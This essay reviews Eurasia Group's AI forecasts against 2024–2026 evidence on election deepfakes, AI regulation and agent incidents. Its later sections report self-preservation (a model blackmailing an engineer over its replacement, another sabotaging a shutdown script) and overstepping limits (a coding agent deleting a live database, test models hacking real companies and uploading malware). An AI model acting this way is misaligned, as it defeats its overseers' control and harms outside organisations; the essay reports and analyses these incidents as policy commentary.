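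Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted before the elections that AI would not cause a flood of misinformation, so they too were assessing their own forecast. Their cost estimate is also weaker evidence against Bremmer and Kupchan than it appears, because Bremmer and Kupchan's forecast was about scale, and a few hundred dollars per video is little for one video but a lot for ten thousand. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the hard part is getting people to see and believe a falsehood, and that AI does little to make this easier. The CETaS findings on who spread the American fakes support this argument.

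Meta's figures support the same conclusion. Clegg (2024), in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*, reported that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections. Meta also took down around 20 covert influence operations and found that AI had made them only slightly more productive. Nick Clegg was Meta's president of global affairs and had a reason to present its platforms as safe. The percentage excludes anything fact-checkers didn't see, and Clegg noted that Russian-linked operators had posted fake videos about the American election on X and Telegram rather than on Meta's platforms. In the month before that election, Meta's image generator refused 590,000 requests to depict the candidates and President Biden. That shows considerable demand, but not how many of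 those users meant to deceive anyone or went to another tool.

Later researchers have been less reassuring. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland, studied the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. Its report, *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), identified 215 incidents and found at least one in 80% of the countries. Foreign actors had produced 20% of the incidents and candidates and parties 25%, while the source of 46% was unknown. AI was described as playing a harmful role in 69% of them. But the researchers drew their cases from media reports, and journalists are more likely to write about a malicious fake than a leaflet translated with AI. The panel also said that the effect on particular elections remained hard to measure.

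The totals in these databases mean little in any case. Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues collected 231 deepfakes around the American election alone for *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, more than the panel counted worldwide. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) cites an estimate that about 12% of the images in ordinary users' posts on X about that election were AI-generated. Meta's figure of under 1% is compatible with this estimate because it is a share of the misinformation that fact-checkers had rated. Most AI images in politics may be jokes and propaganda that fool nobody, and researchers looking for deception will miss them.

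*Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of Taiwan and India, accepts that deceptive deepfakes were rarer than fact-checkers and journalists had expected, but attributes this less to cost and quality, the usual explanation, than to the risks to the people making the content. Influencers and political consultants made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, because a hidden smear could bring legal trouble or damage their reputation. If so, rules and social norms provided some of the restraint that Bremmer and Kupchan thought was missing.

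An American case fits this explanation. In January 2024, a robocall imitating Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. On 8 February, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing robocall law covered cloned voices, and it later fined the consultant responsible $6 million, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

The studies also found harm that would not show up in an election result. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, Stockwell told a British parliamentary committee about deepfake pornography of female politicians, which could deter women from standing. A real candidate received online abuse after an edited profile picture led people to believe the candidate was fake. In America, some people dismissed Biden's televised withdrawal from the race as a deepfake because of the colour of his skin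 on screen. Bremmer and Kupchan had warned that fakes would be used to "discredit real evidence", but in this case suspicion alone led people to reject it.

The evidence supports the prediction that domestic and foreign actors would use generative AI in campaigns, but not the prediction of "political chaos on an unprecedented scale".

### GZERO's verdict

GZERO's reviewer conceded part of this. He wrote that AI had distorted politics "in places like Romania, South Korea, and Pakistan", but that the technology was still at an early stage and would cause far greater disruption. He thought Musk's influence on Trump made that even more likely, since Musk owns an AI company. He did not say what AI had done in the three countries, though its role was different in each.

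Romania had the most serious electoral crisis of the three. Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, unexpectedly won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November, and the Constitutional Court annulled the vote twelve days later. Romanian intelligence documents described a coordinated TikTok campaign that involved paid influencers and some 25,000 accounts that became active shortly before the vote. Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (2024) reported that investigators were looking into fake accounts and poor enforcement of TikTok's policies, and cited Romania as a case where deepfakes did not seem to be the main problem. The court did mention the opaque use of "artificial intelligence" in its ruling, so the reviewer had some basis for including Romania. But the published evidence was mostly about accounts, money and TikTok's recommendation system, which decides what users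 see and is AI in a broad sense. Bremmer and Kupchan had written "algorithm-driven" as well as "AI-created", so Romania is their best example if disinformation only has to be one of these, but a weak one if it has to be both.

In South Korea, a law in force from January 2024 banned the use of deepfakes in campaigning during the 90 days before an election, and officials found nearly 400 violations before the parliamentary vote in April. People clearly tried to use AI, but South Korea is a poor example of ungoverned AI because it banned election deepfakes and enforced the ban. The more serious threat to its democracy came on 3 December, when President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament and the election commission. Yoon later defended this partly by casting doubt on the security of the country's elections, as right-wing YouTube channels had done for years, and none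 of this required generative AI.

The best-known use of AI in Pakistan's election hardly distorted it. Imran Khan was in prison during the campaign, and his party used a clone of his voice to deliver speeches based on notes he had passed to his lawyers. *AI-pocalypse Now?* (Carr and Köhler 2024) lists Pakistan with India and Indonesia among the countries where campaigns used AI most, including for messages from candidates. There were also malicious fakes, such as a recording just before the vote in which Khan seemed to call for a boycott. But the authorities had jailed the country's most popular politician and they suspended mobile phone services on election day, both of which surely distorted the election more than any recording did.

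With his remark about infancy, the reviewer again defends the forecast on timing, but the forecast had described disinformation as a danger for 2024 in particular. More importantly, he did not judge the main forecast of "Ungoverned AI", which he himself summarised as technology outstripping governance. He cited no law, treaty or company commitment in his verdict. He left out the AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty, which complicate the forecast, and the veto of SB 1047, which was the best evidence for it.

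In "AI unbound", published in January 2025, Bremmer and Kupchan acknowledged that the EU, the Council of Europe and the UN had all produced notable initiatives in 2024. They argued that these would not "keep pace with technological advances" without sustained support from governments and companies. They also discussed the defeat of SB 1047. This is a better assessment of the 2024 forecast than the official verdict, but few readers would look for it in the introduction to a new forecast.

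## The 2025 forecast: AI unbound, and what 2026 has added

"AI unbound" ranked eighth on the list Eurasia Group published on 6 January 2025, four places below the previous year's AI risk, but its forecast was no milder. Bremmer and Kupchan expected governments to weaken the few AI rules they had while companies released models that acted on their own and increasingly resisted human control. They thought developers would face serious limits only when they ran short of data, computing power, energy or money.

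### Rules in 2025

Most of the predictions about American policy came true within the year. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day in office, and Congress passed no comprehensive AI law. Its best-known AI legislation of 2025, the Take It Down Act, covers only intimate images published without the subject's consent, including deepfakes. Both outcomes were easy to predict, since Trump had promised to revoke the order and Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law under Biden.

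Bremmer and Kupchan also wrote that California's failed bill, SB 1047, might "make a comeback this year". A much weaker version became law when Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It mostly requires developers to publish the precautions they have chosen, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. The law still adds legal duties in the state where most leading American developers are based, whereas Bremmer and Kupchan had forecast "the erosion of what few governance frameworks exist".

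Eurasia Group was right about the mood in Europe, where it saw signs of "buyer's remorse and regulatory fatigue". In February 2025 the European Commission dropped a planned directive on liability for harm caused by AI. In November it proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by up to 16 months. But the Act's bans and its duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule, so European companies had more AI rules to follow in December than in January.

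The Paris summit in February focused on growth, as predicted, though its hosts had renamed it the "AI Action Summit" before the forecast appeared. The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing declaration, and Vice President JD Vance told the audience that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. Bremmer and Kupchan also expected Trump to dismantle the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for coordinating technology policy, and to step back from the G7's joint work on AI. The council did not meet in 2025, but the G7's leaders, including Trump, issued a statement on AI in June, mainly about its economic benefits.

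The forecast's most important claim about diplomacy was that the United States and China would reach no meaningful agreement on AI safety, and they didn't. Bremmer and Kupchan expected relations to collapse that year and thought this would prevent an agreement. Relations steadied instead, so hostility can't have been the only obstacle, and their explanation looks incomplete.

### Agents, resistance and accidents

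The agents arrived quickly. Less than three weeks after the forecast, OpenAI launched Operator, which uses a web browser on its user's behalf, and by summer many programmers were handing whole tasks to tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Whether models could also "create self-replicas", as Bremmer and Kupchan predicted, depends on how much help they get. For *RepliBench* (2025), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, divided self-replication into steps such as obtaining computing power and copying a model's files. The best model completed many steps but struggled to pass identity checks and to keep a copy running for long. The researchers concluded that the models they tested did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

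Signs of resistance to human control did increase. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4, in a fictional scenario where an engineer was about to replace it, often tried to blackmail the engineer. The same month, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 trials, although the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. Both groups designed their tests to provoke bad behaviour, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary use. They still fit the forecast, because Bremmer and Kupchan had predicted only signs of resistance.

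The accidents Bremmer and Kupchan imagined were much larger than anything that happened in 2025. In one, an AI that manages supply chains causes shortages of essential goods, and in another, trading agents set off a market failure. In the year's best-known accident with an agent, a Replit coding tool deleted one company's live database in July after its user had told it to change nothing. In November Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude Code for most of the work in a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations, but people had chosen the targets. Bremmer and Kupchan wrote that the risks of a catastrophic accident or an "uncontrollable AI 'breakout'" would grow. A year without a catastrophe neither refutes nor supports that claim.

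### "A bit early"

GZERO Media's reviewer called this the hardest of the ten risks to evaluate because so much AI development happens out of view. The reviewer concluded that the forecast "may have been a bit early" and gave two reasons, both about China.

One was that China had forced the Trump administration to allow exports of AI chips. Bremmer and Kupchan had called the deteriorating US-China relationship the "biggest danger" in AI governance, so a truce removes part of their argument. But the chip decision brings the world closer to "AI unbound", because export controls were among the few strong limits any government had put on AI development, and Washington loosened them under pressure from Beijing. In *Top Risks 2026*, Bremmer and Kupchan describe how Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US Treasury 15% to 25% of their revenue from chip sales in China, and argue that controls meant to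 protect national security had become a source of income.

The other reason was the Communist Party's ability to keep AI from disrupting its politics. This is a fair description of China, and *Top Risks 2026* gives a good example. The government restricts chatbots designed to maximise engagement, which Bremmer and Kupchan say Xi Jinping regards as "spiritual opium". But the forecast was that *most* governments would choose lighter regulation, and one strict government does not contradict that. Bremmer and Kupchan took their examples mainly from Washington, Sacramento and Brussels, none of which the reviewer discussed.

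So neither reason addresses the claim about light regulation, even though the reviewer listed that claim first when summarizing the argument. The difficulty of seeing inside AI companies doesn't apply to that claim either, because laws, vetoes and summit declarations are public. Bremmer's video look-back at the 2025 list doesn't address it, and GZERO Media's written summary of the video doesn't mention AI.

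### Models that left their tests

The forecast's warnings of danger have held up better than the reviewer expected. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September 2026 in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were supposed to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but an error in a test environment built by an outside partner had left them connected.

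One model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Another, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. A third spent a long time checking whether its surroundings were real, wrongly concluded that it was inside a copy of the entire internet, and stopped when it identified its mistake. When Anthropic re-ran parts of that case, the model usually continued, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

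In July Anthropic described these cases as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models, but it later withdrew that judgement. Its investigators found that Mythos 5 had explained away strong evidence that it was on the real internet, and that clearer evidence did little to change its behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic also admitted that its pre-release checks had not warned of a problem this severe.

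Meta and Google had similar cases. Meta said in August that one of its models had hacked another company after a testing partner's error gave the model internet access, according to CP24's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). CBS News counted it as the third such case in recent weeks in *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. In May, Google's Gemini models entered the systems of three companies during a test by the security firm Irregular and reportedly took no information, according to Kerns (2026), *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*.

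The Wall Street Journal called the Google case a "breakout", the word Bremmer and Kupchan had used, but "uncontrollable" would be too strong for any of these incidents. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the exercise. People had also given the models internet access by mistake and deliberately switched off safeguards that come with the public versions. However, a separate incident weakens the case for blaming human error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after testers had given it internet access on purpose.

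The review's verdict of "a bit early" is reasonable for the half of the forecast about danger, because one of Anthropic's four incidents took place in January 2026, within weeks of the review. The reviewer was also right that much of this happens out of view, since Anthropic did not identify the January incident until August. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reported in September that Google learned of its own incidents at the end of July but decided that they did not require public disclosure.

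Bremmer has since put more emphasis on the risk that people will use AI to trigger a catastrophe they can't control. The description of his September programme, GZERO Media's *AI is changing the doomsday equation* (2026), gives this risk more weight than the idea that AI will end the world on its own.

### More law in 2026

AI regulation has moved away from the forecast in 2026. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to examine general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). The first serious test of these powers may be the formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI that the Commission planned to open, possibly before the end of December, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters on 4 December.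 Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, in which case the EU's new powers would not apply to the incidents that best fit the forecast.

American states have gone further than Bremmer and Kupchan expected when they dismissed state laws as a "confusing patchwork". New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's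 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws are still modest, and they regulate what companies disclose far more than what they build. California's SB 53 was already in force when Gemini entered the three companies' systems in May, but under its definitions, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if someone is killed or injured.

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. Trump's budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order in which he directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened states with the loss of some broadband funding. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for legislation to override the more burdensome laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself,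 and states have so far continued to regulate AI. Illinois passed its law seven months after the order, and New York was registering developers in November 2026.

A forecast is early if events later move towards it. Light regulation was a good description of 2025 but has become less accurate since, so "early" is the wrong word for this half of "AI unbound". GZERO's reviewer could have marked it mostly right. The pessimism about diplomacy, however, still fits. Bremmer himself sees little progress of any kind. The description of GZERO Media's August video *Lack of AI governance is a real threat* (2026) says he explains why "almost nobody is actually governing" AI. A month later, in GZERO Media's *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (2026), he discussed why the United States and China seemed to be heading for confrontation over AI instead of cooperation.

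### AI eats its users

GZERO Media's review called the "AI unbound" forecast a bit early. Less than two weeks later, on 5 January 2026, Bremmer and Kupchan published their next AI forecast, "AI eats its users". It starts from the absence of rules, which it refers to as the scenario they had warned about in "AI unbound", and describes AI companies as "unconstrained by guardrails".

In the new forecast, Eurasia Group predicts that AI companies, under pressure to earn back enormous investments, will copy the worst habits of social media. It lists advertisements placed in conversations, the exploitation of personal data, erotica, and companions built to keep people talking. It also argues that AI "can't live up to investors' expectations in the short term", because models remain unreliable and most businesses adopt them slowly. The resulting disappointing revenue would push companies to make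 more money from their users.

Advertising arrived on schedule when OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for users of its free and cheapest versions. The company labels them, keeps them apart from the answers and says they do not influence what the chatbot writes. Bremmer and Kupchan had warned of advertising that users could not tell from neutral information. ChatGPT's advertisements are not yet like that, although social media also began with discreet ones. Competition has also given companies a reason to avoid advertising. Anthropic promised the same month to keep Claude free of it, and used the promise to attract customers.

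Evidence supporting the forecast came sooner on sexual content. In the days around its publication, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, were posting large numbers of sexualised images of real women on the social network X, made without the women's consent. One of xAI's first responses was to limit image generation on X to paying subscribers. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, so companies were slightly more constrained than the forecast implied. OpenAI announced erotica for verified adults in October 2025 and then postponed it.

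The evidence on companions is mixed. *Top Risks 2026* cites a 2025 survey in which 42% of American high-school students said that they or their friends had used AI for companionship, and 19% said the same of romantic relationships. Asking about friends inflates such figures, because several respondents may know the same user. In a later Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion, according to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Those who used it as a friend were lonelier, but lonely people may be more likely to seek one out. About 93% of the young people had at least one strong in-person friendship, which is hard to reconcile with the forecast's "angry and alienated generation", at least for now.

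Bremmer and Kupchan's forecast has so far been weakest on revenue, which they wrote would have to grow tenfold to justify the investment. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue at a rate of about $100 billion a year by July 2026, up from roughly $30 billion at the start of the year. Expert forecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of 2026. The companies' costs have grown too, but if customers are willing to pay this much, the companies are under less pressure to exploit them than the forecast assumed. This is particularly true of Anthropic, which earns most of its money from businesses.

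Bremmer and Kupchan have a better case on the wider economy, where they expected real productivity gains to take time. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of such gains "debatable and not large".

In a box in the same chapter, "Bubble trouble", Bremmer and Kupchan consider what would happen if the AI boom collapsed. They say they are not predicting a change in investors' mood or its timing, so a reviewer can't judge them on whether a crash happens. They estimate that a fall in share prices like that of 2000 could cut American households' wealth by 8% and tip the country into a recession, probably a short one. By November there had been no such fall, and Furman was still writing about a stock market boom.

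Bremmer and Kupchan wrote in the box that, by some measures, AI investment accounted for most of America's growth in the first half of 2025. That claim already needs a caveat. Furman estimates that building data centres has so far added only about 0.3% to American GDP, because most of the money is spent on imports.

GZERO Media had not published a review of the 2026 list by 5 December. Bremmer was due to give his annual speech on global politics on 7 December (GZERO Media, *Ian Bremmer's 2026 State of the World Speech*, 2026).
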